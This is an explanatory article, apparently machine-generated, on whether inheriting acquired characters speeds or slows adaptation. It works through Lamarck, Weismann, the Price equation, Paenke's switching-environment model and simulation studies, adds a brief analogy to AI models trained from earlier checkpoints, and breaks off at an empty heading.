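# When inheriting acquired characters speeds or hinders adaptation: evolutionary models and their predictions for AI lineages

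## What it means to inherit an acquired character

An acquired character is a change that an individual undergoes during its life through learning, use, injury or some other effect of its surroundings. It is inherited if some or all of that change passes to offspring. Biologists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether and where this happens. Whatever the answer, researchers can use mathematics and simulation to study whether a lineage would adapt faster or slower if offspring started life with some or all of the changes their parents acquired.

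Suppose a bird lives among red and blue berries, and only the red are safe. It hatches with a slight preference for red, falls ill from blue berries a few times, and ends up with a strong preference. If its chicks hatch with the strong preference, they avoid the illness. If the red berries turn poisonous a generation later, the same chicks do worse than chicks with little to unlearn. And if the parent's illnesses damaged its liver, and the chicks inherit the damage together with the preference, the parent's learning harms them as well as helping them. Population-genetic models quantify these effects. Their predictions depend on how long conditions last, whether new conditions demand the opposite behaviour, whether the young can detect the change, and how much damage is inherited along with the gains.

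### Lamarck's idea and Weismann's objection

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck based his theory of evolution, published in *Philosophie zoologique* in 1809, on the inheritance of acquired characters. He stated two laws. The first is that frequent use of an organ strengthens and enlarges it, while lasting disuse weakens it until it disappears. The second is that offspring inherit these changes if both parents have them. Giraffes that stretched for leaves would thus have calves with slightly longer necks, and those calves would stretch in turn. Lamm and Jablonka point out in *Lamarck's Two Legacies* that most biologists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Charles Darwin, took the inheritance of such changes for granted. Lamarck's own contribution was the claim that the changes could add up to new species.

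Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, restate the Lamarckian scheme in modern terms as three conditions: an environmental factor causes a heritable change, the change is targeted to particular genes, and it helps the organism cope with the factor that caused it. In the Darwinian scheme, changes arise at random and the environment affects only which of them spread. The Darwinian scheme needs less machinery because nothing has to direct a change to the right gene.

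Lamarck and his followers had useful changes in mind. In the narrower meaning of "acquired character", a change counts only if the organism has done something to produce it. Lamm and Jablonka give the example of a shattered bone, which doesn't count when freshly broken but does once it has healed crooked. A meerkat's learned skill in handling scorpions also counts. The wider meaning includes changes that merely happen to the organism, such as the fresh fracture. It is more useful for studying how fast a lineage adapts, because a mechanism that transmits the skill may also transmit the fracture.

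In *Essays upon Heredity and Kindred Biological Problems*, a collection published in English in 1889, the German biologist August Weismann denied that acquired characters are inherited. Eggs and sperm come from germ cells, which some insect embryos separate from the rest of the body at the start of development and other animals separate later. Weismann held that changes in the body do not cause corresponding changes in the substance that germ cells pass from generation to generation. A pianist's practice alters the muscles of the hand and the nerve centres that coordinate them. For a child to inherit the result, practice would also have to alter the pianist's germ cells in exactly the way that makes a later embryo build such nerve centres. A germ cell contains no hand or nerve centre, so this would have to be a molecular change that took effect only after thousands of steps of development.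 Weismann knew of no force that could produce it. Biologists now use the term Weismann barrier for the separation that keeps changes in the body from altering what germ cells transmit.

In October 1887 he also began an experiment, cutting off the tails of twelve white mice and breeding from them. He repeated this with some of their young, through five generations of docked parents. By January 1889 he had 901 offspring, and none had a tail shorter than the 10.5 to 12 millimetres normal for newborn mice. Weismann conceded that this alone was no disproof, since an effect might need more generations to show. But the mice were strong evidence against the cases his opponents relied on, such as a tailless cat with tailless kittens, in which a single injury to one parent had supposedly reappeared at once. Koonin and Wolf fairly object that the experiment barely touches Lamarck, who claimed that animals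 pass on the useful results of exercise, not amputations. The case against inheriting the results of exercise rested on the missing mechanism, since the mice were evidence only about injuries. Whether natural selection could favour a barrier to such inheritance is a separate question that depends on inherited damage.

### Genotype, phenotype and the transmission share

The models need definitions of genotype and phenotype that don't assume a particular mechanism of inheritance, such as DNA. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2013) defines both by function. The genotype is what passes from one generation to the next, and the phenotype is what determines an individual's survival and reproduction. Some organisms pass on states of gene activity without changing the DNA sequence, for instance through chemical marks on the DNA. Biologists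 call this epigenetic inheritance and often contrast it with genetic inheritance, but under the functional definition whatever the offspring receive is part of the genotype.

An individual is then a link between two genotypes, the one it received and the one it hands on. Under Darwinian inheritance the two differ only by random mutation. Under Lamarckian inheritance the second also carries some of what happened to the individual in between. These are the ends of one scale, and the position on it is the transmission share, *q*: the fraction of a newly acquired change that offspring inherit. Paenke (2008), in *Dynamics of Evolution and Learning*, writes it as λ and uses it as follows. Let *x* be the tendency toward a good behaviour that a parent inherited, and *p* the tendency it has after learning. Before mutation, its offspring inherit

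*x*′ = *q p* + (1 − *q*) *x*.

Suppose the bird hatched with a 0.6 chance of choosing a red berry and learning raised this to 0.9. Its chicks start at 0.6 if *q* = 0, at 0.75 if *q* = 0.5, and at 0.9 if *q* = 1. The value of *q* does not specify how much the parent learned, which is *p* − *x*, or how long the inherited change lasts in later generations. How long it lasts depends on a second quantity, the reset share *r*, which is the fraction of accumulated acquired change that disappears between generations. If *r* is 0.2 and nobody learns anything new, a change of size 1 shrinks to 0.8, then 0.64, then about 0.51.

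Paenke also gives a more general classification that does not depend on a single number. Write γ(*x*, *e*) for the genotype that an individual hands on if it received *x* and lived in environment *e*, and φ(*x*, *e*) for the phenotype it develops there. Because mutation is random, the definitions compare expected values, written E. There is no Lamarckism if the environment makes no difference to the expected genotype handed on:

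E[γ(*x*, *e*′)] = E[γ(*x*, *e*″)] for every *x* and every pair of environments.

There is weak Lamarckism if this equality fails for at least one genotype and one pair of environments. Pure Lamarckism demands much more. Offspring that learned nothing at all would have to show the phenotype that their parent reached by learning:

E[φ(*x*, *e*′)] = E[φ(γ(*x*, *e*′), *e*₀)], where *e*₀ stands for the absence of learning.

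In the berry example, inheritance is not Lamarckian when *q* = 0, purely Lamarckian when *q* = 1, and weakly Lamarckian in between. The definition of the weak form is broad enough to include the effect of a poison that pushes the germ cells in a consistent direction, even if that direction is unrelated to anything the parent learned. It does not include the effect of a poison that only makes mutations more frequent, equally in all directions, because the expected genotype stays the same.

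Paenke points out that the pure form is hard to identify in practice because chicks also learn. An observer who sees a grown chick with a strong preference for red cannot tell whether the chick inherited the preference or learned it. To find out, an experimenter has to test chicks before they learn, or raise them in surroundings where they cannot learn the preference.

How hard pure Lamarckism is to achieve depends on how genotype and phenotype relate. If genes build a brain that then learns, writing what it learned back into the genes requires working out which genes would have built the trained brain. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, observe that this means running development and learning in reverse, which is hard because both are complicated, non-linear and partly random. The difficulty disappears when one object serves as both genotype and phenotype. Many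 programs that search for solutions by mutation and selection represent each candidate as a string of numbers, improve the string by local trial and error, and copy the improved string into the next generation. In these programs, copying alone meets Paenke's condition for pure Lamarckism.

Learning can affect evolution even under Darwinian inheritance, where offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. In the Baldwin effect, learning changes which genotypes selection favours, because individuals born close to a useful behaviour can learn the rest and so leave more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan showed in a simulation that ordinary selection accounts for all the genetic change, and *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on their paper, restates the point. A fair test of Lamarckian inheritance therefore compares two populations that both learn. If the Darwinian population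 cannot learn, the test cannot separate the value of learning from the value of passing on what was learned.

### What "adapting better" can mean

Which of two populations adapts better can depend on the measure. The simplest measure is speed, meaning how many generations a population needs to reach the best genotype or some fixed level of performance. Another is average fitness over time, where fitness means success in surviving and reproducing. A third is recovery after conditions change, which includes how far fitness falls and how many generations it takes to return to its old level.

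These measures can produce different rankings in practice. Paenke reviews experiments by Whitley and colleagues on standard optimisation problems, in which Lamarckian search found a good solution sooner on every problem, but Darwinian search ended with a better solution on some of them. Which method looks better therefore depends on when the experimenter stops the run. In Paenke's own simulations, Lamarckian inheritance helped when the environment switched rarely and hurt when it switched often. Those simulations measure average fitness between generations 1,000 and 2,000, a range chosen to exclude the initial climb. A high average is also compatible with poor recovery, since a population may do very well for 95 generations and almost die out in the next five.

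For deciding which of two populations prevails, the relevant measure is the long-term growth rate. Let *W*ₜ be the factor by which a population multiplies in generation *t*. A population that starts with *N*₀ members has *N*₀ × *W*₁ × *W*₂ × … × *W*_T members after *T* generations. Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the long-term growth rate Λ is the average logarithm:

Λ = (1/*T*) × (ln *W*₁ + ln *W*₂ + … + ln *W*_T), for very large *T*.

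A population whose growth factor alternates between 2 in good generations and 0.4 in bad ones shrinks by about 11 percent per generation on average, even though the arithmetic mean of the two factors is 1.2. Each pair of generations multiplies the population by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the average factor per generation is the square root of 0.8, about 0.894. In logarithms, (0.693 − 0.916)/2 gives Λ ≈ −0.11. A thousand individuals become 2,000, then 800, then 1,600, then 640, and after twenty generations about 107 remain. Growth at the arithmetic mean, 20 percent per generation, would have produced more than 38,000.

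A rival population that just replaces itself each generation, with a constant factor of 1, has the lower arithmetic mean but wins easily. Rivoire and Leibler give the general result for large populations that grow in the long run, in an environment whose statistical pattern stays the same. The population with the higher Λ almost surely outgrows the other, whose share falls to zero. If total numbers are capped, the loser almost surely goes extinct. The example meets the growth condition if all the factors are doubled, to 4 and 0.8 against a steady 2. Both populations then grow, and the steady one still takes over.

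The damage comes from everyone having a bad generation at once. If a random half of the individuals in every generation left 2 offspring on average and the other half left 0.4, the population would grow by 20 percent each generation. This is because fitness is averaged arithmetically within a generation, while growth factors multiply across generations. A way of inheriting that raises fitness a little in most generations can therefore lose to one that avoids the occasional collapse. A result about average fitness over time, such as Paenke's, is not enough by itself to show which population would displace the other.

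### How quickly the environment changes

Most of the models come down to how well the parents' conditions predict those of the offspring. The usual measure is autocorrelation, *a*, which expresses how closely conditions in one generation resemble those in the previous one. Rivoire and Leibler describe the environment by the trait value *x*ₜ that would be best in generation *t* (here *x* belongs to the environment and no longer to the bird) and let it move by the rule

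*x*ₜ = *a x*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ,

where *b*ₜ is a fresh random disturbance with mean zero. At *a* = 0 each generation faces an independent draw, and the parents' experience says nothing about what is coming. As *a* approaches 1 the optimum drifts slowly. The correlation between conditions *k* generations apart is *a* raised to the power *k*, so it fades over a typical time of −1/ln *a* generations: about 1.4 generations for *a* = 0.5 and about 9.5 for *a* = 0.9. The size of the swings is a separate property. An environment can change slowly and still travel far.

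Models with only two possible environments usually count the generations between switches instead. They also show how a switch affects behaviour that used to work, which autocorrelation does not measure. In a conflicting change, behaviour that was good becomes bad, as when the red berries turn poisonous. If a third, harmless kind of berry appears instead, the old preference still keeps the chicks safe.

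### The same question for AI models

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine how the model behaves. When developers train a new model from the checkpoint of a deployed one, the new model starts with whatever skills and defects earlier training left in the weights. A series of models made this way is an AI lineage. Copying the weights is pure Lamarckism in Paenke's sense, with no Weismann barrier, because the weights that are passed on also produce the behaviour. Starting again from random weights discards the acquired changes, so it falls at the Darwinian end of the scale.

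## How passing on learned gains speeds adaptation in a stable environment

If the best behaviour stays the same from one generation to the next, what a parent learned is still right for its young. Natural selection would move the population toward that behaviour anyway, but an equation from population genetics separates how much inherited learning adds from what selection does alone.

### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

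The American geneticist George Price published the equation in 1970. Let *x* be the tendency that an individual inherited, *w* the number of its offspring, and Δ*x* the average amount by which its offspring's inherited tendency differs from its own. With bars for averages over all parents, the population's mean tendency changes in one generation by

Δ*x̄* = Cov(*w*, *x*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*x*)/*w̄*.

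The first term in the sum is the selection term, because the covariance, Cov(*w*, *x*), is positive when individuals with a higher *x* leave more offspring. The second, the transmission term, is the average difference between parent and offspring, with each parent counted once for every offspring it leaves. The equation is true by definition, so it holds for any kind of inheritance.

Under Darwinian inheritance, Δ*x* comes from mutation alone. If mutations raise *x* as often as they lower it, the transmission term averages zero and only selection moves the mean. Under Lamarckian inheritance, Δ*x* also includes *q*(*p* − *x*), the part of the parent's learning that is passed on. When parents generally learn in the right direction, this term moves the mean toward the optimum even if all parents have the same number of offspring.

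In a simple example, two birds hatch with a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of picking the safe berry, and they leave one chick and three chicks respectively. The parents' mean is 0.5. If the chicks receive only what their parents inherited, their mean is (0.4 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.55, so selection has added 0.05. If each parent also raises its chance by 0.3 through learning and passes on half of that gain, the chicks start at 0.55 and 0.75. Their mean is then 0.70, and the extra 0.15 is the transmission term.

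Learning can change the selection term too, under either kind of inheritance, and the Baldwin effect works entirely through that term.

### Closing a gap of ten units

In Rivoire and Leibler's model, fitness falls off in a bell curve around the optimum. If the optimum stays fixed, selection moves the population mean a fraction of the remaining distance to it each generation. That fraction is σ²/(σ² + *S*²), where σ is the spread of the trait in the population and *S* is the width of the bell curve. The fraction stays constant once mutation replaces the variation that selection removes. If the curve is seven times as wide as the population's spread, the fraction is 1/50, or 2 percent.

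In a hypothetical example, a population starts 10 units from a fixed optimum. Each generation, selection closes 2 percent of the remaining gap and learning closes 20 percent, and offspring inherit the whole gain from learning. After *t* generations, the gap is 10 × 0.98ᵗ with selection alone, 10 × 0.8ᵗ with inherited learning alone, and 10 × (0.98 × 0.8)ᵗ with both.

| Generation | Selection alone | Inherited learning alone | Both |
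|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Selection alone would need about 110 generations to get as far as inherited learning gets in ten. Letting the Darwinian population learn too makes little difference. Its adults get 20 percent closer to the optimum during their lives, but each new generation starts again from where its parents began.

This result assumes that the optimum does not move, that learning moves the trait toward it, and that transmission is complete. With *q* = 0.5, inherited learning closes only 10 percent of the gap per generation, leaving 3.5 units after ten generations. With *q* = 0.1, it contributes no more than selection does. If learning instead widens the gap by 20 percent per generation, inheritance compounds the error, and the gap grows from 10 units to 62 in ten generations.

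The illustration also ignores a loss of variation. If every individual closes 20 percent of its own gap, the differences between individuals shrink by 20 percent too. Two birds at 10 and 8 units from the optimum have offspring at 8 and 6.4, so the difference between them falls from 2 to 1.6. After ten generations it is about 0.2. Unless mutation restores the variation, selection has less and less effect, so the true figure for "both" lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The loss of variation hardly matters when there is one optimum and learning leads to it, but matters more when there are several.

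### Experiments on speed

Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Lamarck's Revenge*, compared the two kinds of inheritance in simulated robots that learned in both conditions. Each robot had a body of up to ten modules and a controller that drove its joints. A newborn got a mixture of its parents' bodies and a mutated copy of the fitter parent's controller. It then had 280 trials to improve the controller at moving through a series of target points. In the Lamarckian condition, the program wrote the improved settings back into the robot's genotype before it reproduced. In the Darwinian condition, offspring received only the settings the parent had started with, plus mutation. Populations of 50 evolved for 30 generations, and the researchers repeated each condition 20 times.

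The Lamarckian populations ended with average fitness about 25 percent higher than the Darwinian populations. They reached the Darwinian populations' final level by about generation 14, which saved about 112,000 learning trials per run. Their newborns were also fitter before they had any trials of their own. Inheritance might not have helped them, because a child's body differs from its parents' bodies, and a controller tuned to one body may work badly in another. In both conditions, offspring whose bodies more closely resembled the fitter parent's did better, and this link was stronger under Lamarckian inheritance. Two earlier studies by the same group, in which robots only had to learn to move, also found a Lamarckian advantage.

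Most older comparisons also found that Lamarckian inheritance speeds adaptation in a stable environment. In work by Julstrom that Paenke reviews, Lamarckian populations found shorter tours on average after a fixed number of generations on a variant of the travelling-salesman problem. Paenke also reviews work by Ku and Mak, in which Lamarckian inheritance found good networks with feedback connections faster. Lamarckian inheritance also did much better in the stable version of Sasaki and Tokoro's simulated world, where networks had to tell food from poison. But Paenke points out that most of these runs were short.

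Researchers disagree somewhat about how much inheritance adds once a population can learn. Gruau and Whitley (1993), in *Adding learning to the cellular development process*, evolved small networks to compute logical functions such as parity, which is whether a row of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. They compared Lamarckian inheritance with two forms of uninherited learning and with no learning. They concluded that uninherited learning can improve the search as much as Lamarckian inheritance. According to Paenke's account of the same experiments, Lamarckian populations found the target function earlier.

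The advantage is clearest when the fitness landscape has a single peak. *Analysis of the Effects of Lifetime Learning on Population Fitness* (Yehoshua, 2010) modelled a population of four-digit binary strings whose fitness was twice the number of ones. Each string learned by trying all four one-digit changes and keeping the best. With Lamarckian inheritance, the population converged on 1111 in about four generations on average, much sooner than with learning that was not inherited or no learning.

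### Lost diversity and local optima

A population can also settle on a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though a better one exists further away. In *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994) modelled fitness functions where this happens to Lamarckian populations and to populations without learning, but populations that learn without passing on what they learned reach the global optimum. This could explain why Lamarckian search ended with the poorer solution in some of their benchmark runs.

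Yehoshua worked through a case with the same four-digit strings and a less helpful fitness function. The best string, 1111, scores 15, and 0000 scores 14. The scores of the other strings fall as their binary values rise, from 13 for 0001 to 0 for 1110. A string one digit away from the best can therefore score 0 until it learns. The Lamarckian population settled on 0000 in 60 generations, and the population without learning settled on the same string in 75. The population with uninherited learning took 95 generations but settled on 1111.

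The scores explain much of this. Repeated learning leads eleven of the sixteen possible strings to 0000 and only five to 1111, and Lamarckian inheritance makes the learned changes part of the strings passed on. Interbreeding makes this worse, because if 0000 and 1111 swap ends at a single cut, four of the six mixed strings they can produce lead back to 0000. When learning changes a string's score but not the string, all four neighbours of 1111 score 15, and selection preserves them. The advantage of uninherited learning seems to need a fairly large population, however. A population of 1,000 strings settled where the calculation for an infinite population predicted, but a population of 100 did not.

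Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, proved how large the difference can become. They call evolution without learning "Darwinian" and evolution with uninherited learning "Baldwinian". Their problem is a string of *n* binary digits divided into blocks of length *k*. Counting from the left, each block earns full credit only when it is all ones, and the first incomplete block scores higher the fewer ones it contains. A lineage that keeps one individual, and replaces it whenever a mutant does at least as well, repeatedly gets stuck on a block of zeros.

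Without learning, escape requires a single round of mutation to turn all *k* zeros into ones. With learning, mutation needs to change only *k* − 1 of them, because learning can change the last. If *k* is 4 and a mutant has changed only one zero, learning leads it back to four zeros, which its offspring inherit under Lamarckian inheritance. With uninherited learning, the mutant gets the same score as its parent but keeps the changed digit, so further changes can accumulate over the generations until learning can complete the block. The expected number of generations grows in proportion to *n*ᵏ⁺¹ without learning, *n*ᵏ with Lamarckian inheritance and *n*² with uninherited learning. For *n* = 100 and *k* = 4, ignoring constant factors, these are ten billion, a hundred million and ten thousand generations.

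However, learning itself takes evaluations, and uninherited learning must be repeated in every generation. If each learning step takes *n* evaluations, the total for uninherited learning rises to *n*⁴, because every new individual must repair many nearly complete blocks that a Lamarckian one would have inherited whole. The Lamarckian total is then about the same as the total without learning, *n*ᵏ⁺¹. By total evaluations, uninherited learning is the slowest method for *k* = 2, level with the others for *k* = 3, and the fastest from *k* = 4 upward.

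The same paper reports 540,000 runs on each of two problems about networks of linked nodes. The first task was to split the nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The two kinds of inheritance were almost equal on it in both speed and final score. The second task was to pick as many nodes as possible without picking two that share a link. Uninherited learning usually did better on this one. In one set of large networks, it picked an average of 42.1 nodes, compared with 37.8 for inherited learning and 30.7 for no learning. But learning on this task only removed nodes that clashed, so Lamarckian offspring inherited a smaller selection. Learning that could also add nodes might narrow the difference.

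Benito and colleagues also found that populations stayed more diverse throughout with uninherited learning than with Lamarckian inheritance, as the shrinking differences in the ten-unit example suggest. Body shapes in Luo and colleagues' robots also lost variety faster under Lamarckian inheritance. Luo and colleagues interpret this as quicker convergence on superior bodies, which is plausible because the best bodies looked much alike in both conditions by the end. Diversity alone does not ensure a good result, though. In the node-picking task, the populations without learning were more diverse than the Lamarckian ones but scored lower.

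One compromise is to let only some individuals pass on what they learned. Houck, Joines and colleagues (1997) tested this on a range of fixed problems in *Empirical Investigation of the Benefits of Partial Lamarckianism*. By Yehoshua's account, neither always transmitting nor never transmitting was consistently quicker to reach the best known solution, and partial transmission gave the best balance between solution quality and computing effort. Benito and colleagues could not confirm a general benefit. Their best setting was to transmit in 15 percent of cases on the node-picking task and 90 percent on the splitting task, so the mixture moved toward whichever pure strategy did better. These percentages are not quite equivalent to the transmission share *q*. If one individual in five passes on everything it learned, the average inherited gain is the same as with *q* = 0.2 for everyone, but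 four in five pass on an unaltered genotype, which preserves more variety.

### The slower Baldwin route

When learning isn't inherited, learned gains have to enter the genotype through selection. The standard example is Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, in which each genotype set 20 possible connections in a small neural network as present, absent or open to learning. Only one complete arrangement out of about a million had any value. According to the course notes *GAs in Scientific Models*, half the genes in the starting population were learnable, a quarter specified a connection and a quarter specified none. Each individual had 1,000 learning trials, in which it set its learnable connections at random. Over 50 generations the population with learning converged on the right network, while a population without learning could not find it.

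An individual with seven correct connections and 13 learnable ones has a 1 in 8,192 chance of success per guess, or about 11 percent over 1,000 guesses. With ten of each, its chance over 1,000 guesses rises to about 62 percent. Selection can therefore favour individuals that inherit more correct settings long before any individual inherits all 20. In the Price equation, learning creates a covariance between *x* and *w* where there was almost none, and the transmission term stays at zero. Under pure Lamarckian inheritance, the first individual to guess right would pass all 20 settings to its offspring in a single generation.

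Selection for starting with the best string weakens as learning becomes easy. In Yehoshua's single-peak example, when learning was not inherited, only 54 percent of the final population had the string 1111. Individuals with any of the four neighbouring strings could reach 1111 in one learning step and scored just as well, so selection did little to remove them.

Selection can also improve the ability to learn without improving performance at birth. Researchers have since shown this in networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. They briefly trained each network and selected the best performers, but gave the offspring the parents' weights from before training, with random noise added. After 4,000 generations, the untrained networks were no better at the task than at the start, but training them to a fixed standard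 took 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597. Unlike Luo's Lamarckian robots, which inherited much of the solution, these networks inherited a starting point from which they could learn it faster.

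## Why inherited learning can hurt when the environment switches

When an environment reverses, offspring that inherited their parents' learning start life with the wrong behaviour. In *On the Adaptive Disadvantage of Lamarckianism in Rapidly Changing Environments*, Paenke, Sendhoff and colleagues (2007) used a small simulation to find out when this disadvantage outweighs the faster adaptation that inherited learning brings while the environment stays the same. They wanted to explain why Lamarckian inheritance may be so rare in nature, and concluded that it can leave a population less prepared for future changes.

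### Two environments and two phenotypes

The model, inspired by an earlier one by the biologist Eva Jablonka and colleagues, has two environments and two phenotypes. Each phenotype suits one environment, where its fitness is twice that of the other phenotype. In the berry example, red berries are safe in one environment and blue berries in the other, and every bird becomes either a red-eater or a blue-eater. Each bird inherits a tendency, which is its chance of becoming one or the other if it learns nothing. The population always has 100 members, which reproduce asexually in proportion to their fitness. Mutation changes the inherited tendency at random by about 0.0001 per generation, which the researchers kept low so that the effect of inherited learning would stand out.

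Learning makes the wrong phenotype less likely. Hogrefe (2012), in a student report with the same title as the paper, gives the rule. If *u* is the inherited chance of the wrong phenotype, the chance after learning is

*u*^(1/(1 − *L*)),

where *L* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. At *L* = 0 the exponent is 1 and nothing changes. At *L* = 0.5 the chance is squared, and at *L* = 0.75 it is raised to the fourth power. The exponent works like a number of attempts. With *L* = 0.5 a bird gets two independent tries, and it ends up with the wrong phenotype only if both fail.

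Offspring then start with their parent's inherited tendency plus the fraction *q* of what learning added to it, even if that parent happened to develop the wrong phenotype.

### Entrenchment and escape

Suppose *L* = 0.5 and *q* = 1, with no selection or mutation. A lineage starts with an even chance of either phenotype. After two tries, its first generation has a 0.75 chance of having the right one. The next generation inherits that 0.75 chance, raises it to 1 − 0.25², or about 0.94, and passes that on. If *q* = 0 instead, every generation starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.75 by learning.

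When the environment switches, the Lamarckian heir has a 0.94 tendency toward what is now the wrong phenotype. Both tries fail with probability 0.94², or about 0.88, so it has about a 12 percent chance of the right phenotype. Its descendants recover over several generations.

| Generation after the switch | Chance of right phenotype, *q* = 1 | Chance of right phenotype, *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 75% |
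| 2 | 23% | 75% |
| 3 | 40% | 75% |
| 4 | 64% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 75% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

Before the switch, the Lamarckian lineage was ahead by 19 percentage points for a single generation. If the differences are added up from that generation on, the lineage takes until the eleventh generation after the switch to recover its losses. Partial transmission reduces the loss. After the same two generations of learning, the first heir to face the switch has a 45 percent chance of the right phenotype if *q* = 0.5, and a 70 percent chance if *q* = 0.1.

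Inherited learning entrenches a phenotype faster than it can reverse it. While the environment lasts, each generation squares the remaining tendency toward the other phenotype, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039. After a switch, the other phenotype is the better one, but a bird that almost always reaches for red berries rarely discovers that the blue ones have become safe. With two tries, learning can at most double the small tendency that remains in each generation.

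| Generations of learning before the switch | Remaining tendency toward the other phenotype | Generations until it exceeds one half again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.000015 | 16 |

Each extra generation before the switch therefore doubles the recovery time. In the simulations, mutation limits this increase because it keeps restoring a little of the lost tendency.

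If the environment switches in every generation, the lineage never recovers. Starting from an even chance, its successive chances of the right phenotype are 75, 44, 81, 35, 88, 23, 95 and 10 percent. It gradually becomes a specialist for whichever environment came first, and its average chance falls toward 50 percent. If individuals with the right phenotype leave two offspring and the others leave one, the specialist lineage multiplies by 2 and by 1 in alternate generations, growing 32-fold over ten generations. The lineage that stays at 0.5 multiplies by 1.75 in every generation, growing about 269-fold over the same period. The arithmetic means, 1.5 and 1.75, make the gap look smaller than it is. Because Paenke and colleagues measured average fitness, their results may understate how badly a Lamarckian population would do in direct competition.

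### Results at different rates of change

Paenke and colleagues ran the full model, with selection and mutation, for values of *q* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and for intervals between switches from 1 to 200 generations. They tested learning rates of 0.5 and 0.75 with both regular and random switches, and averaged 25 runs for each combination.

In all these settings, *q* = 0 gave the highest average fitness when the environment switched often, and *q* = 1 did when it switched rarely. Under rapid change, a Darwinian population can settle on a tendency that lets individuals learn either phenotype fairly well. A Lamarckian population keeps moving toward the current optimum, so on average it spends more time far from the phenotype it needs. When switches are rare, the same fast movement helps, because the poorly adapted generations after a switch are few compared with the well-adapted ones that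 follow. Higher mutation rates weakened this pattern but did not reverse it.

When the environment switched at intermediate intervals, a moderate *q* did worse than either a lower or a higher one. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a regular switch every 20 generations, average fitness was lowest at *q* = 0.4. The worst value of *q* was lower when the environment changed more slowly.

A rough calculation suggests that a lineage with *q* = 0.4 becomes entrenched within twenty generations but escapes too slowly after the switch. Without mutation, its tendency toward the other phenotype would fall from 0.5 to about 0.00006 in that time. When rare, that tendency grows by at most 40 percent per generation, compared with 100 percent at *q* = 1. If mutation kept it from falling below 0.001, a lineage with *q* = 1 would need about 10 generations to bring it back above one half. A lineage with *q* =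 0.4 would need about 20, and by then the environment is switching back. A lineage with a very low *q* changes too slowly to become entrenched.

### Letting transmission and learning evolve

In a second experiment, each individual carried its own value of *q*, which mutated and passed to offspring like the inherited tendency. There were 100 runs for each interval, with a learning rate of 0.5 and regular switches. When the starting population contained the whole range of *q* values, most runs ended with a low *q* if the environment switched every 10 generations or faster, and with a high *q* if it switched every 15 generations or slower. Selection among individuals could therefore usually bring the transmission share close to its best value.

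When every individual instead started at *q* = 0, a high *q* evolved only if the interval was at least 25 generations. Paenke and colleagues attribute the difference to the poor performance of intermediate values. A population that begins without Lamarckian inheritance has to pass through these values in small steps, and selection pushes it back toward *q* = 0.

By itself, the harm from switching explains the absence of Lamarckian inheritance only for characters whose best form reverses about every ten generations. The barrier of intermediate values extends the explanation to intervals of about 20 generations. Many conditions last far longer, and for those the model predicts that Lamarckian inheritance should spread if organisms have any means of it. Its rarity then needs another explanation, such as the lack of a mechanism or the inheritance of damage.

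The learning rate that evolves also depends on how much learning offspring inherit. A third experiment fixed *q* and let the learning rate evolve. Populations with *q* = 1 evolved a higher learning rate than populations with *q* = 0 when switches came less than 60 generations apart, and a lower one when switches were rarer. Strong learning helps after a switch because it compensates for a bad inheritance. The heir in the worked example, with its 94 percent tendency toward the wrong phenotype, has a 12 percent chance of reaching the right one at *L* = 0.5, but a 72 percent chance at *L* = 0.95, which amounts to 20 tries. In a stable period, a good inheritance makes strong learning less necessary, so selection for strong learning weakens.

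The learning rate also affects how *q* evolves. When the two evolved together and learning carried no penalty, the learning rate quickly became high. Individuals could then do well from almost any starting point, and *q* reached only intermediate values even in slowly changing environments.

### Neural networks that must unlearn

Paenke's model represents behaviour as a single number, but Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) had earlier obtained a similar result with neural networks in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance of Acquired Characters*. Each individual was a network that gained or lost energy according to how well it told food from poison, and learning adjusted the strengths of its connections. The researchers varied the fraction of these adjustments that offspring inherited. When the rules for telling food from poison changed over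 the generations, the populations ranked in the opposite order from the stable version. Those that inherited less of their parents' learning behaved more steadily and stayed more adaptable, and the population that inherited none adapted best.

*The relationship between learning and evolution in static and dynamic environments* (Rocha, Cortez and Neves, 2000) also found Lamarckian inheritance preferable in fixed environments and Darwinian inheritance more robust in changing ones. Their later paper, *Evolutionary Neural Network Learning Algorithms for Changing Environments*, gave each method equal computing time, which matters because learning that isn't inherited has to start afresh in every generation. Populations of 20 networks evolved for 1,000 seconds, and each network trained for 50 passes through the data per generation.

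In one task, the networks had to judge whether a row of six binary digits contained an odd number of ones, and all 64 correct answers flipped every 20 seconds. In another, they had to learn the colours of 27 blocks in a cube, which the researchers repainted every 20 seconds in a fixed rotation. Two more tasks used real data on car evaluations and on the choice of contraceptives in Indonesia, with 50 of the 300 training examples replaced every 50 seconds. The researchers also ran a gradual version of each task, in which one example changed per second. Uninherited learning had the lowest average error in every case, by a statistically significant margin. On the gradual tasks, a single network that simply kept training did worst, because it could not unlearn what it had learned at the start.

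Rocha and colleagues suggest that populations whose learning was not inherited had evolved good starting weights instead of a final solution. Starting weights from which training quickly leads to either answer would serve the same purpose as the tendency of 0.5 in the worked example. But reversal cannot be the whole explanation for their results. In the two tasks with real data, the new examples came from the same database as the old ones, so the relation between a car's features and its rating did not change, yet the Lamarckian populations still did worse. They may have fitted the current examples too closely or lost too much variety, and the experiments do not separate these possibilities.

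### Changing environments where inheritance still wins

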